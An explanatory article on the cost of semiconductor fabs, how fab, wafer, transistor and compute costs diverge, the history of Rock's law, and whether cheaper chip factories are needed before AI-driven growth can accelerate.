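# Chip factory costs and whether they must fall before technological growth can accelerate

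## What is the claim that chip factories must get cheaper first?

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on discs of silicon. In 2026, a fab for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars. The price of these fabs has risen for about half a century, while the price of a given amount of computing has collapsed.

Some people who write about the long-run future expect technological growth to accelerate as AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, with each round coming sooner than the last. The gating claim holds that this acceleration cannot begin until chip manufacturing gets cheaper, because AI systems run on chips made in factories called fabs. How plausible this is depends largely on which cost has to fall, since the costs of a fab, a wafer, a transistor and a calculation do not move together.

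### How a fab turns silicon into chips

*6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes how chips are made. Li wrote it for ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines that print circuit patterns. Manufacturers slice a bar of nearly pure silicon into thin discs called wafers, usually 300 mm across, and polish them. Machines coat the wafer with thin films and a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto it (lithography), etch the pattern into the surface, and fire ions into the silicon to create transistors, the tiny electronic switches that make up every chip. They repeat this cycle for each layer. A modern chip has up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. Finally, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into a few dozen large chips or thousands of small ones. Apple's A16 phone chip holds 16 billion transistors.

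A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so fabs make chips in air about 10,000 times cleaner than the air outside. Some chips still don't work. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is hard to keep high because each chip goes through more than a thousand process steps, according to KLA, which sells inspection equipment to fabs. If each of a thousand steps went right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, only about 37% of the chips would work.

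A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). As the journalist Samuel K. Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense*, that length matched the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, until the mid-1990s. Each generation made features about 30% smaller in both directions, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and let twice as many fit. Since then, the lengths in the names have shrunk faster than the parts. In the 2 nm class, which reached volume production in 2025, neighbouring gates are still more than 40 nm apart. But a new node still fits more transistors onto the same wafer, which is what matters for cost. Moore's law, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals.

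### Four costs that come apart

Fab cost is the total outlay to build and equip one plant. Cost per wafer is that outlay, plus materials, power and wages, divided by the number of wafers the plant processes. Cost per transistor is the wafer's cost divided by the number of working transistors on it, so it depends on node and yield. The unit cost of compute is the price of a given amount of calculation. Researchers usually quote its inverse, price-performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* measures this as the number of floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, the standard measure of arithmetic speed) that a dollar buys in graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work.

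Some invented round numbers show how far the four can diverge. Suppose an old fab cost $20 billion and its successor, one node later, costs $30 billion. Each starts 50,000 wafers a month, each owner writes the plant off over five years, and the plant is the only expense counted. The new node fits twice as many transistors on a wafer at the same yield. Because those transistors also switch faster, the chips from one wafer do 2.5 times as much calculation per second.

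| | Old fab | New fab | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per fab | $20 billion | $30 billion | +50% |
| Plant cost per wafer | $6,667 | $10,000 | +50% |
| Plant cost per transistor (old fab = 100) | 100 | 75 | −25% |
| Plant cost per unit of compute (old fab = 100) | 100 | 60 | −40% |

Computing became 40% cheaper even though the fab cost 50% more. Lower yield could offset part of this gain. If 80% of the old chips worked but only 60% of the new ones did, the new wafer would have 1.5 times as many working transistors instead of twice as many, and the cost per transistor would not fall.

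The price of a chip also includes the profit of the firm that designed it. In *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a discussion that began in 2023 on the web forum LessWrong, one participant cited reports that Nvidia kept 80–90% of the sale price of its AI chips as profit. Another objected that the figure left out the cost of research, and probably of testing and packaging. Even if the margin were much smaller, competition between chip designers could lower the price of compute without any change inside fabs.

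Total spending can rise even while every unit cost falls. Bruegel (2024), an economics think tank in Brussels, put the cost of training a single frontier AI model at $1,000 in 2017 and nearly $200 million in 2024. It expected that cost to reach billions of dollars by 2030, despite a rapid fall in the cost of each operation.

### Growth that keeps speeding up

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. Growth is hyperexponential, or super-exponential, when that percentage keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is hyperexponential growth that follows the formula x(t) = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and x grows without limit as t approaches the fixed date T. It occurs when the yearly increase is proportional to the square of the current size.

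The table gives the years that pass before a quantity has grown by each multiple, for three series of doubling times.

| Growth so far | Doublings of 10, 10, 10 … years | Doublings of 10, 5, 2.5 … years | Doublings of 10, 5, 3.3 … years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ×4 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| ×8 | 30 | 17.5 | 18.3 |
| ×16 | 40 | 18.75 | 20.8 |
| ×1,024 | 100 | 19.98 | 29.3 |

If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, every doubling uses half of the time left before year 20, so the total never passes 20 years. Call the total S = 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …. Halving every term gives S/2 = 5 + 2.5 + …, which is S without its first term, so S − S/2 = 10 and S = 20. Infinitely many doublings fit into those twenty years, and the path is exactly the hyperbola with T = 20.

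Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee an end date, though. In the last column, the nth doubling takes 10/n years. Growth speeds up forever, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so there is no year by which all the doublings would be complete. Ten thousand of them would take about 98 years.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord proves that a feedback loop with a fixed minimum duration cannot reach infinity in finite time, however much each cycle adds. In one of his examples, computers speed up their own designers, so successive doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, and growth would reach infinity after four years. He then points out that there are practical limits to how fast anyone can produce a new generation of chips. He treats hyperexponential growth (faster than exponential) that never reaches infinity in finite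 time as the default case. The claim that chip factories must get cheaper first is therefore best read as a claim about hyperexponential growth in general, whether or not it would reach infinity in finite time.

Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) treats the final date as a sign that the model has stopped applying or that some factor outside it has taken over. Futurists call this sort of transition a "technological singularity". Sandberg found nine meanings of the term in use, including accelerating change and the emergence of superhuman intelligence.

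### Three versions of the gating claim

The strong version of the claim is that the cost of building a chip factory must fall before growth can accelerate. The middle version is that the unit cost of compute must fall. The weak version is only that the world's total computing power must grow, at whatever price.

Under the strong version, the $30 billion fab in the example above is a step in the wrong direction, but under the middle version it is just what growth needs. Total computing power can grow even if the unit cost stays flat, as long as buyers spend more and chipmakers build more fabs of the same kind. Under the weak version, a fab's cost therefore matters little, except so far as it limits how many get built.

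The middle version has a long pedigree. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines joining the community of computer scientists. Let c be the size of that community, humans and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the yearly spending on machines. Then

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

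Spending adds machine researchers at the current price of computing, and that price falls faster the more researchers there are. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of the original size would halve the cost of computing every four years, which he took as the normal rate. The equations combine to give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, where c is the size of the research community, machines included, relative to its original size. Once c is large, the squared term dominates and growth is hyperbolic. If R = 0.1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community, c reaches infinity in about 11 years.

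Solomonoff thought the critical part of the equations was the continued exponential fall in the cost of computation. He admitted that, for technologies nobody had yet discovered, there was only faith based on past performance. If x stays at 1, the community grows by the same amount R each year. If spending also rises in proportion to the community, growth becomes exponential, but its rate stays constant. So acceleration in this model seems to need a rising x, unless spending grows faster than the community it pays for. But the equations don't specify what makes x rise, and they don't include the cost of a fab. Software that got more research out of the same chip would have the same effect as a cheaper chip.

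Ray Kurzweil's model of accelerating returns, as Sandberg reconstructs it, is closer to the weak version. In the model, knowledge and technology drive each other, which by itself produces exponential growth. Growth becomes faster than exponential because Kurzweil also multiplies by the resources for computation, which grow exponentially on their own. If those resources are held constant, growth is only exponential.

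### Where the argument about fabs comes from

The strong version of the claim has no standard statement. The closest is *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which describes the costs and risks of chip factories as a possible major limit on Moore's law and treats Moore's law as important to any forecast of a Singularity.

Gwern starts from whole brain emulation, a simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original does. Estimates of the computing speed it needs run from 10^18 to 10^43 operations per second. Reaching such speeds requires Moore's law to continue, which in turn requires large-scale production of cheap processors in ever more advanced chip factories (fabs). Gwern says a fab cost $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010, and cites Rock's law, the observation that fab cost doubles about every four years. Gwern thinks a leading-edge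 fab might pass $100 billion after inflation in the 2020s or 2030s, which by several of the estimates would be well before computers were fast enough for emulation. The worry is that at some point nobody will pay for the next fab because it would be bad business.

The essay also reproduces a consultant's 2012 estimate that the cost per gate (a small logic circuit of a few transistors) would be higher at the 20 nm node than at 28 nm. This is the more serious part of the case, because an expensive fab can pay for itself if it makes cheap transistors. If its transistors cost more than the last generation's, they have to be faster or use less energy to justify the expense.

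Even at its strongest, Gwern's argument requires only that the cost of a fab stay within what the market for chips will fund, not that it fall. The essay quotes the best reply, which Ross made in 2003: a $100 billion fab would be economical if it made so many transistors per penny that it could undercut a $10 billion competitor, provided someone could raise the capital. So far, chipmakers have found the money. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all brought processes of roughly the 2 nm class into volume production in 2025.

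Gwern argues that slower progress in chips would hold back brain emulation in particular, because AI built from scratch might need much less hardware if someone found efficient algorithms. But the AI of the 2020s was built from scratch and turned out to need enormous computing power too, as Bruegel's figures for training costs suggest. The worry about fabs is therefore more relevant to today's AI than Gwern's distinction implies.

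The forum discussion of price-performance approaches the question through economic growth. Its opening post fitted a hyperexponential curve to the computing power a dollar had bought since 1900, and estimated that the current doubling time was 0.93 years and falling. A former chip designer replied that the last three 100-fold gains had taken 6, 9 and 11 years. Those figures imply that the doubling time has lengthened from about 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7.

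Another participant found the case for hyperexponential growth stronger in David Roodman's model of world output, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, in which output reaches infinity at a finite date. This participant added in *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* that a singularity in GDP "may imply/require a similar trend in Moore's law eventually", though there was room to grow for a while just by using more chips. The remark is only parenthetical, but it combines the middle and weak versions of the claim, since more chips would be enough at first and each unit of computing would have to get cheaper later. How long more chips would be enough depends on what a fab costs and how many the industry can afford to build.

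## What does a leading-edge fab cost today, and what does the money buy?

A leading-edge fab costs roughly $20 billion to build in 2026, but companies seldom publish the cost of a single plant. One of the closest available figures comes from a November 2026 tax filing by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, Apple and many others. TSMC is considering a site in Brazos County, Texas, that would make 2 nm or more advanced chips from 2031. The plan totals $22.6 billion, of which $14 billion would go on tools and equipment (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*).

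Even this figure may cover more than a single fab. The site would hold "one or more" of them, according to HardverFokusz's *22,6 milliárd dolláros gyárat tervez a TSMC Texasban* (2026), and it includes a shop for making masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern for lithography. TSMC might build in Arizona instead, according to WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026).

Other estimates are similar. Quartz puts the cost of a single plant at $10–20 billion or more. The consulting firm BCG estimated that a new 2 nm-class fab starting production in 2026 would cost $35–43 billion, but that includes ten years of operating costs.

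### Where $20 billion goes

Most of the money buys machines. Brian Potter's *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab*, published in May 2024, estimates that tools make up 70–80% of the total cost and the building 20–30%. Services such as air handling, exhaust and water account for close to two-thirds of the building's cost, compared with less than 20% for a family house. Quartz, which draws on Potter's analysis, reports that lithography takes about 20% of the total and that machines for etching and depositing thin films take 40–50% of the equipment budget. For a $20 billion fab with a quarter of its cost in the building, those shares give roughly the following amounts.

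| Part of the fab | Share of total | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shell, floors and other building work | 8% | $1.7 billion |
| Air, exhaust, water and other services | 17% | $3.3 billion |
| Lithography tools | 20% | $4 billion |
| Etching and deposition tools | 30–38% | $6–7.5 billion |
| Other tools (inspection, cleaning, polishing and so on) | 18–25% | $3.5–5 billion |

Recent American projects spend a smaller share of their budgets on tools. Tools make up 62% of TSMC's Texas budget and 65% of the $17 billion that Samsung first committed to its plant in Taylor, Texas, or $11 billion, with the other $6 billion for construction. A new site needs roads, substations and water treatment that an older campus already has, and construction is expensive in the United States.

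### Why the building is so expensive

The two Intel fabs described in ENR's *Intel’s $20B Arizona Chip Plant Project Poised to Make National Impact* are each about 21 metres tall and have four levels, only one of which is the cleanroom where machines make the chips. The level above it holds fans and the equipment that controls temperature and humidity. Of the two levels below, one carries pipes for liquids and gases and the other holds utilities.

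Three of the four levels therefore support the fourth. The most advanced plants meet the ISO Class 1 standard, which allows at most ten particles about the size of a virus or larger in a cubic metre of air. Filters often cover the entire ceiling, and fans push air through them day and night.

The floor must also stay still, because a tool that prints features a few nanometres out of place ruins the wafer. One demanding standard, VC-E, limits floor vibration to 3.12 micrometres per second. At that speed, an object would take almost nine hours to move ten centimetres. To meet such limits, builders pour separate slabs for the sensitive tools and leave gaps between those slabs and the rest of the structure. This is partly why Intel's two new Arizona fabs needed about 300,000 cubic metres of concrete.

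Water is expensive for a similar reason. Machines rinse wafers repeatedly, and ordinary water would leave minerals behind, so the fab purifies its own. An average plant uses 10 million gallons (38 million litres) of ultrapure water a day, according to Quartz, and producing it takes 40–60% more water than that.

A large fab can also draw 100 megawatts of electricity. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $70 million a year, which is small next to the cost of the plant. The equipment that delivers the power without interruption costs more. Fabs need it because a brief failure can spoil wafers in many machines at once.

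### Why a fab needs so many tools

Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* says that a typical fab contains 1,200 tools, each costing millions of dollars, and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. It needs so many tools because each wafer goes through many steps. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month starts about 68 an hour. If each wafer goes through a thousand steps, the fab has to carry out 68,000 steps an hour. Assuming an average tool processes 60 wafers an hour, the fab needs more than 1,100 tools, even if none ever stops for repairs.

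Newer nodes need more expensive fabs partly because each wafer goes through more steps. Each major node has historically added 5–15% to the number of mask layers, according to BCG, and each layer adds steps. At 10% per node, three nodes add about a third more layers (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). To keep making the same number of wafers, a fab needs roughly a third more tools and a larger cleanroom to hold them. The tools also get more expensive, because smaller features require more precise etching and deposition.

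Labour is a much smaller part of the cost. Leading-edge fabs automate nearly everything, partly because people bring in dirt. BCG expected operating labour costs to stay fairly stable even as the costs of maintenance, materials and utilities rose.

### The price of an EUV machine

The most expensive single tools are the EUV lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Only ASML makes them. They use 13.5 nm light, which both air and glass absorb, so they have to work in a vacuum and steer the light with extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses.

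High-NA EUV is the newest version. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The smallest feature a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength divided by the NA:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

Here k is a constant that depends on the process. Standard EUV machines have an NA of 0.33 and High-NA machines have 0.55. With the same wavelength and k, High-NA machines can print features 40% smaller (0.33/0.55 = 0.6), so about 2.8 times as many fit into a given area.

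Quartz puts the price of a High-NA machine at about $380 million and that of the previous generation at about $183 million. These are press figures, as ASML's financial reports give revenue, not list prices. High-NA systems lowered ASML's gross margin in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, so the company earns a smaller margin on them than on the rest of its business, even at about twice the price of the previous generation. The machines are still rare. ASML booked revenue for two in the last quarter of 2025, and AlphaSense's *ASML Holding NV Earnings* counts two more in the first quarter of 2026.

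AlphaSense reports that ASML has agreed with customers on price increases for its most critical products. The increases will have some effect in 2027 and their full effect from 2028.

The $4 billion lithography budget for the $20 billion fab above would buy about 22 standard EUV machines or 10 High-NA machines, with nothing left for other lithography tools. But a fab also needs many older, cheaper ones, because most layers don't require the finest patterns.

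### Why TSMC is waiting until 2030

TSMC plans to adopt High-NA in 2030 because it expects the technology to be mature by then and its cost to suit volume production. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave these reasons on the company's October 2026 earnings call, which 张 reports in full in *台积电法说会*. Wei denied that adopting High-NA later than competitors would put TSMC at a disadvantage. TSMC's next major process, A14, should reach volume production in 2028, so it will start without High-NA.

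The choice between standard and High-NA EUV machines depends on the cost of each finished layer. A standard machine can print very fine patterns by exposing the same layer two or more times with different masks, but each extra exposure requires more deposition and etching. One High-NA exposure can replace several of these exposures and the steps that go with them. If a High-NA machine costs twice as much and works at the same speed, it saves money when it eliminates enough of this extra work. A faster and more reliable machine would recover its cost sooner, so the cost per wafer could fall by 2030 even if the machine's price did not.

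High-NA optics also print only half the usual area in one exposure, so a very large chip, as many AI chips are, may need two exposures that line up exactly. Larger masks would solve this. ASML and TSMC are working on a 12-inch mask, with a pilot line due by 2031 and production in 2033, according to AlphaSense.

Intel has moved earlier. In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using High-NA for certain layers of some laptop processors made on its 18A process. Intel can make those layers on either type of machine with matching yields. That is good evidence that High-NA works in volume production, but not that it is cheaper.

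BCG estimated that a 2026 fab would cost $35–43 billion, a third to two-thirds more than the fabs of a few years earlier, and named rapid adoption of High-NA as one of the main reasons. Because of TSMC's decision, a TSMC fab that opens in 2026 avoids that expense.

### What the announced totals cover

Headlines about chip factories often give figures much larger than $20 billion. These totals usually cover several fabs and often include packaging plants, where machines assemble finished chips into usable components.

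| Project | Announced total | What it covers | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | $265 billion | 12 fabs, packaging plants, a research centre | 4 nm now, then 3 nm, 2 nm and A16 |
| TSMC, Texas (proposed) | $22.6 billion | One or more fabs, a mask shop | 2 nm or beyond |
| Intel, Arizona (Fabs 52 and 62) | $20 billion | Two fabs | Intel 18A, 2 nm class |
| Terafab, first stage | $16.8 billion | First part of a combined chip and packaging campus | Intel 14A |
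| Terafab, up to four phases | $55–119 billion | Fabs, packaging, masks, power generation | Beyond 2 nm |

In July 2026, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $165 billion to $265 billion. The extra money would pay for at least four more 2 nm fabs and packaging plants, according to *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026). *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (Chen, 2026) puts the whole plan at 12 fabs and a research centre. Dividing $265 billion by 12 gives about $22 billion per fab, which is close to the Texas figure. This is a crude average because the total includes the packaging plants and the research centre, and the fabs are for different nodes.

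The plan may already be out of date. At a groundbreaking ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December 2026, Wei announced a further $100 billion, which would bring the total to $365 billion. But EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) notes that the latest formal statements from TSMC and the US government still give the total as $265 billion.

These plans stretch over many years, so TSMC's capital spending is a better guide to what it is actually paying. It expects to spend a record $60–64 billion in 2026, which would cover nearly three projects the size of the Texas one. The same budget also has to pay for packaging and for converting older production lines, such as 5 nm equipment being adapted to make 3 nm chips. In the next few years TSMC intends to build 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. Analysts expected its spending to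 rise again in 2027, to $75 billion on average, according to 张, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion.

Intel's budget of $20 billion for two fabs is low compared with these, though it matches the company's own figure of about $10 billion for a typical fab. It is a poor guide to the price of a plant that starts construction now, because the project began in 2021, before much of the recent inflation in construction costs.

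Terafab is the hardest of the projects to price. SpaceX and Tesla, both run by Elon Musk, plan to put logic chips, memory, packaging and testing on one campus in Grimes County, Texas. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* puts the first stage at $16.8 billion and the finished campus at more than 100 million square feet (about 9 square kilometres) of manufacturing space. The $119 billion figure is the top of a range for up to four phases. Each phase could make chips on its own, and the company would decide after each one whether to build the next, according to the project description in the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026).

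Some of that money would go on a data centre and a power station, which most fabs don't have. Terafab AI's *Description of Eligible Property*, which covers the first phase in one of two school districts, lists graphics processors, gas turbines and grid-scale batteries alongside the lithography and etching tools.

In the Comptroller's tax estimates for the second phase, the plant's taxable value peaks at $13.5 billion in 2032 and falls 60%, to $5.4 billion, by 2037. Because a fab loses value this quickly, its owner has to earn back most of its cost while the tools are still new.

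Companies generally announce these projects in dollars and floor space, not wafer starts per month, which makes it hard to compare what the money buys. A small research fab that Musk plans in Austin is an exception. In remarks reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki, he told investors it would cost around $3 billion and handle "maybe a few thousand wafers per month". At 3,000 wafers, that is $1 million for each monthly wafer start, compared with $400,000 for a $20 billion fab with 50,000 wafer starts a month. Small fabs are expensive for what they produce because they need at least one of every kind of tool, however little they use it.

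### The same fab in Taiwan and the United States

Tools are the largest part of a fab's cost, and their price varies little by location because a few suppliers sell the same ones to chipmakers everywhere. The cost of the building depends much more on location. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, told investors in January 2023 that buildings and facilities could cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. He attributed the difference to labour, permits, safety rules, inflation and inexperience.

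The Texas filing leaves $8.6 billion for everything except tools and equipment. If the same work cost a quarter as much in Taiwan, the whole project would cost about $16.2 billion there, making the Texas version 40% more expensive. The 40% figure is probably too high, since some of the $8.6 billion may pay for things that cost about the same in both places.

The gap looks smaller over a fab's working life. In 2020, before the current American subsidies, BCG estimated that building a fab and running it for ten years cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan. Government incentives accounted for 40–70% of the difference, or 12–21 of the 30 percentage points, and construction, labour and utilities together accounted for the remaining 9–18.

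Factory wages can explain only a little of this. The Texas project would create slightly more than 2,000 jobs, according to WinFuture. If each cost $150,000 a year, wages would total about $3 billion over ten years, or 7–9% of BCG's total for a 2026 fab. Halving wages would cut that total by about 4%. Labour matters more during construction, which requires thousands of specialised workers, and the United States has too few of them.

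Subsidies have changed the most since 2020. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 introduced a 25% tax credit on eligible investment in American fabs, and Congress raised it to 35% in 2025. Taiwan offers a 5% credit on equipment and a separate one for research. With Taiwan's equipment credit, the Taiwanese version of the Texas fab would cost about $15.5 billion. If all the spending on the Texas fab qualified, it would cost $17 billion with the 25% credit, about 10% more, and $14.7 billion with the 35% credit, about 5% less. At 35%, the federal credit alone could therefore cancel the difference in upfront cost. But as the 2025 law stood, construction had to begin by the end of 2026, so a Texas plant begun in 2027 would not qualify.

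Grants and local tax breaks are smaller. The US government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for Arizona, which is 2.5% of the $265 billion plan. For the second phase of Terafab, the Texas Comptroller estimated that relief from school and county taxes would be worth $597 million over the life of the agreements. Terafab AI put that phase's capital cost at about $23.8 billion in the district concerned, so the relief comes to 2.5%. The Comptroller nevertheless concluded that the company would not invest in Texas without the school tax relief. That conclusion relied partly on information from the company, which stood to gain from the relief.

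Manufacturing abroad still costs TSMC more than manufacturing at home. It expects its overseas fabs to take nearly 2 percentage points off its gross margin in 2026, and 3–4 points in the following years as more American fabs start up. Part of that loss is the ordinary cost of starting a new plant, and TSMC hopes to reduce the rest as its Arizona site grows. BCG's findings give some support for that hope. It found that fabs near other fabs benefit from scale, and that experienced builders finish faster and at lower cost.

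## How fast has the cost of a fab risen?

An average fab cost about $4 million in 1971, and a leading-edge one costs about $20 billion in 2026. That is a doubling every four and a half years on average. Fab cost doubled about every two and a half years between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, and about every seven years after that. Much of the extra money went to larger plants and wafers, so the cost of a fab rose much faster than the cost per unit of capacity.

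### Where Rock's law comes from

Rock's law, as Ross (2003) states it in *5 Commandments*, is that the cost of semiconductor tools doubles every four years. This version covers machines, not whole factories. Arthur Rock was a financier who helped Gordon Moore and others set up Intel in 1968. His remarks on costs come to us through Moore, who first spoke of the law publicly in the mid-1990s and credited Rock, as Ross explains in a passage that *Slowing Moore's Law* reproduces.

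Moore worried about both. He recalled in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) that Intel could buy a furnace or a lithography machine for about $12,000 in 1968. He expected a production tool to cost $12 million by about 1997. A thousandfold rise over 29 years is a doubling every 2.9 years, which is faster than the four years in Rock's law. The tools of 1995 processed hardly any more wafers per hour than those of 1968. Each wafer had 16 times the area, but that offset only a small part of the price increase. Moore also plotted the cost of a plant that starts 5,000 wafers a week. Plants then under construction would cost more than $2 billion, and he expected work on the first $3 billion plant to begin by 1998.

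Rock's version has held up well for lithography machines. Their price rose from $12,000 in 1968 to about $380 million for a High-NA machine in 2026, which is 15 doublings in 58 years, or one every 3.9 years.

The version about whole fabs has a separate history. In the 1980s VLSI Research, a market research firm headed by Dan Hutcheson, published a chart that showed fab costs tending to double every two nodes, which is every four years if a new node takes two years and every six if it takes three. Hutcheson (2006), in *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom*, writes that Hartwig Ruell of Siemens called the trend "Hutcheson's Law" in 1989, Ken Thompson of Intel called it "Rock's Law" in 1994, and Business Week called it "Moore's 2nd Law" in 1996. The last date is probably a little late, because Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, cites a 1995 article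 for that name. If Hutcheson is right about 1994, Thompson gave Rock's name to a chart of fab costs, which may be how a remark about tools came to be treated as a law about fabs.

People still confuse the two versions. The engineering institution IET gives Moore's $12,000 and $12 million as the cost of fitting out an entire fab, which is at least a hundred times too low for either date. The blog Conversable Economist applies the law to whole fabs and says Moore announced it around the same time as his first law, in 1965, three years before Intel existed. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) leaves out the doubling time and says only that the cost of making chips rises exponentially as they get denser. Most people who cite Rock's law now mean the cost of a fab.

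The worry predates all of these names. According to Schaller, Robert Noyce, then Intel's chairman, wrote in 1977 that economics was more likely than physics to limit further miniaturisation. By about 1978 the trade newspaper Electronic News was complaining about the soaring price of equipment, according to TechInsights' *Semiconductor Equipment Too Expensive*. An average fab then cost around $10 million.

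### What fabs have cost since 1966

VLSI Research's series, which Hutcheson includes in his 2006 presentation, is the most useful record of early costs because it also gives each year's capacity. The table combines it with figures for particular plants and with later estimates. The fourth column adjusts for US consumer price inflation, assumed to be 3% a year after 2024.

| Year | What the figure covers | Cost at the time | Cost in 2024 dollars | Wafer starts per month | Wafer diameter |
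|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Average fab | $3 million | $29 million | 4,000 | 51 mm |
| 1971 | Average fab | $4 million | $31 million | 4,000 | 76 mm |
| 1977 | Average fab | $9 million | $47 million | 11,000 | 102 mm |
| 1982 | Average fab | $50 million | $163 million | 11,000 | 102 mm |
| 1985 | Average fab | $100 million | $292 million | 22,000 | 125 mm |
| 1988 | Average fab | $300 million | $796 million | 22,000 | 150 mm |
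| 1991 | Average fab | $650 million | $1.5 billion | 20,000 | 150 mm |
| 1994 | Average fab | $1.2 billion | $2.5 billion | 20,000 | 200 mm |
| 1995 | Leading-edge plants under construction (Moore) | $2 billion | $4.1 billion | about 21,700 | 200 mm |
| 2002 | Average fab | $680 million | $1.2 billion | 20,000 | 200 mm |
| 2005 | Average fab (forecast made in 2003) | $2.7 billion | $4.3 billion | 40,000 | 300 mm |
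| 2010 | Toshiba flash memory plant | $8.5 billion | $12.2 billion | 240,000 | 300 mm |
| 2012 | TSMC Fab 15 | $9.3 billion | $12.7 billion | Unknown | 300 mm |
| 2015 | Leading-edge fab (Quartz) | $14 billion | $18.5 billion | Unknown | 300 mm |
| 2017 | 7 nm fab (estimate by GlobalFoundries' chief executive) | $10–12 billion | $13–15 billion | Unknown | 300 mm |
| 2026 | Leading-edge fab | $20 billion | $19 billion | 50,000 (assumed) | 300 mm |

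Sources price the same 1970s fab at $4 million or $31 million, depending on whether they adjust for inflation. Quartz gives the price at the time, while Brian Potter's *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab*, which Daniel Nenni reposted on SemiWiki, converts it to about $31 million in 2024 dollars. Inflation also explains why Schaller's paper has a fab costing $14 million in 1966. Consumer prices rose 4.7-fold between 1966 and 1995, so VLSI Research's $3 million becomes $14 million in 1995 dollars.

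The averages are a poor guide to the leading edge because they include plants that make older or simpler chips. In 2002, when the average was $680 million, Intel opened a $2 billion expansion called Fab 11X in New Mexico, according to a notice reprinted in Kiel University's *Costs of Chip Production*. Figures for single plants, meanwhile, often come without a capacity. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites a projection of more than $26 billion for a fab that TSMC was preparing to start in 2015. That is more than a leading-edge fab costs in 2026, but without the capacity we can't tell whether the plant was expensive for its size or just very large.

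### How long the cost takes to double

The doubling time follows from any two costs and the years between them:

doubling time = years × ln 2 / ln(later cost / earlier cost)

The cost of a fab rose from $4 million in 1971 to $20 billion in 2024, a 5,000-fold increase, or 12.3 doublings in 53 years. Other pairs of dates give very different growth rates.

| Period | Cost at start and end | Doubling time | Doubling time after inflation |
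|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–2024 | $4 million to $20 billion | 4.3 years | 5.7 years |
| 1971–1977 | $4 million to $9 million | 5.1 years | 10.2 years |
| 1977–1994 | $9 million to $1.2 billion | 2.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 1998–2010 | $1.5 billion to $5 billion | 6.9 years | 9.1 years |
| 2010–2024 | $5 billion to $20 billion | 7.0 years | 9.5 years |

Rock's law, which says the cost of a fab doubles every four years, is roughly right as an average over half a century, but it doesn't fit any of the shorter periods. Costs rose far faster than that between 1977 and 1994 and more slowly afterwards. VLSI Research's average barely changed from 1994 to 1999, then fell by almost half in three years. The figures for the periods after 1998 are rounded and come from individual fabs of unknown size, so a doubling time of seven years could easily be off by a year or two.

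Forecasts that extrapolated from the years of steep cost growth were too high. Schaller projected that a fab would cost more than $10 billion in 1995 dollars by 2005 if the trend continued. That is about $21 billion in 2024 dollars, a level that fabs reached roughly twenty years later than he projected. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson as saying in 2004 that fab costs doubled every three years. Even at Rock's slower pace, the cost of a fab would have risen from $1.5 billion in 1998 to $192 billion in 2026.

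In 1995 Moore thought that "financial realities" would increasingly control the rate of technological progress, because capital costs were rising much faster than the industry's revenue. By September 1997 he had changed his mind, even though Intel had one plant costing $2.7 billion and another that would cost more than $2.5 billion once full. He called the sums absurd, but told Gibbs in *Gordon E. Moore* that the cost "hasn't proven to be the barrier people thought it would" and that capital didn't seem to be short.

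### Hutcheson's case against the law

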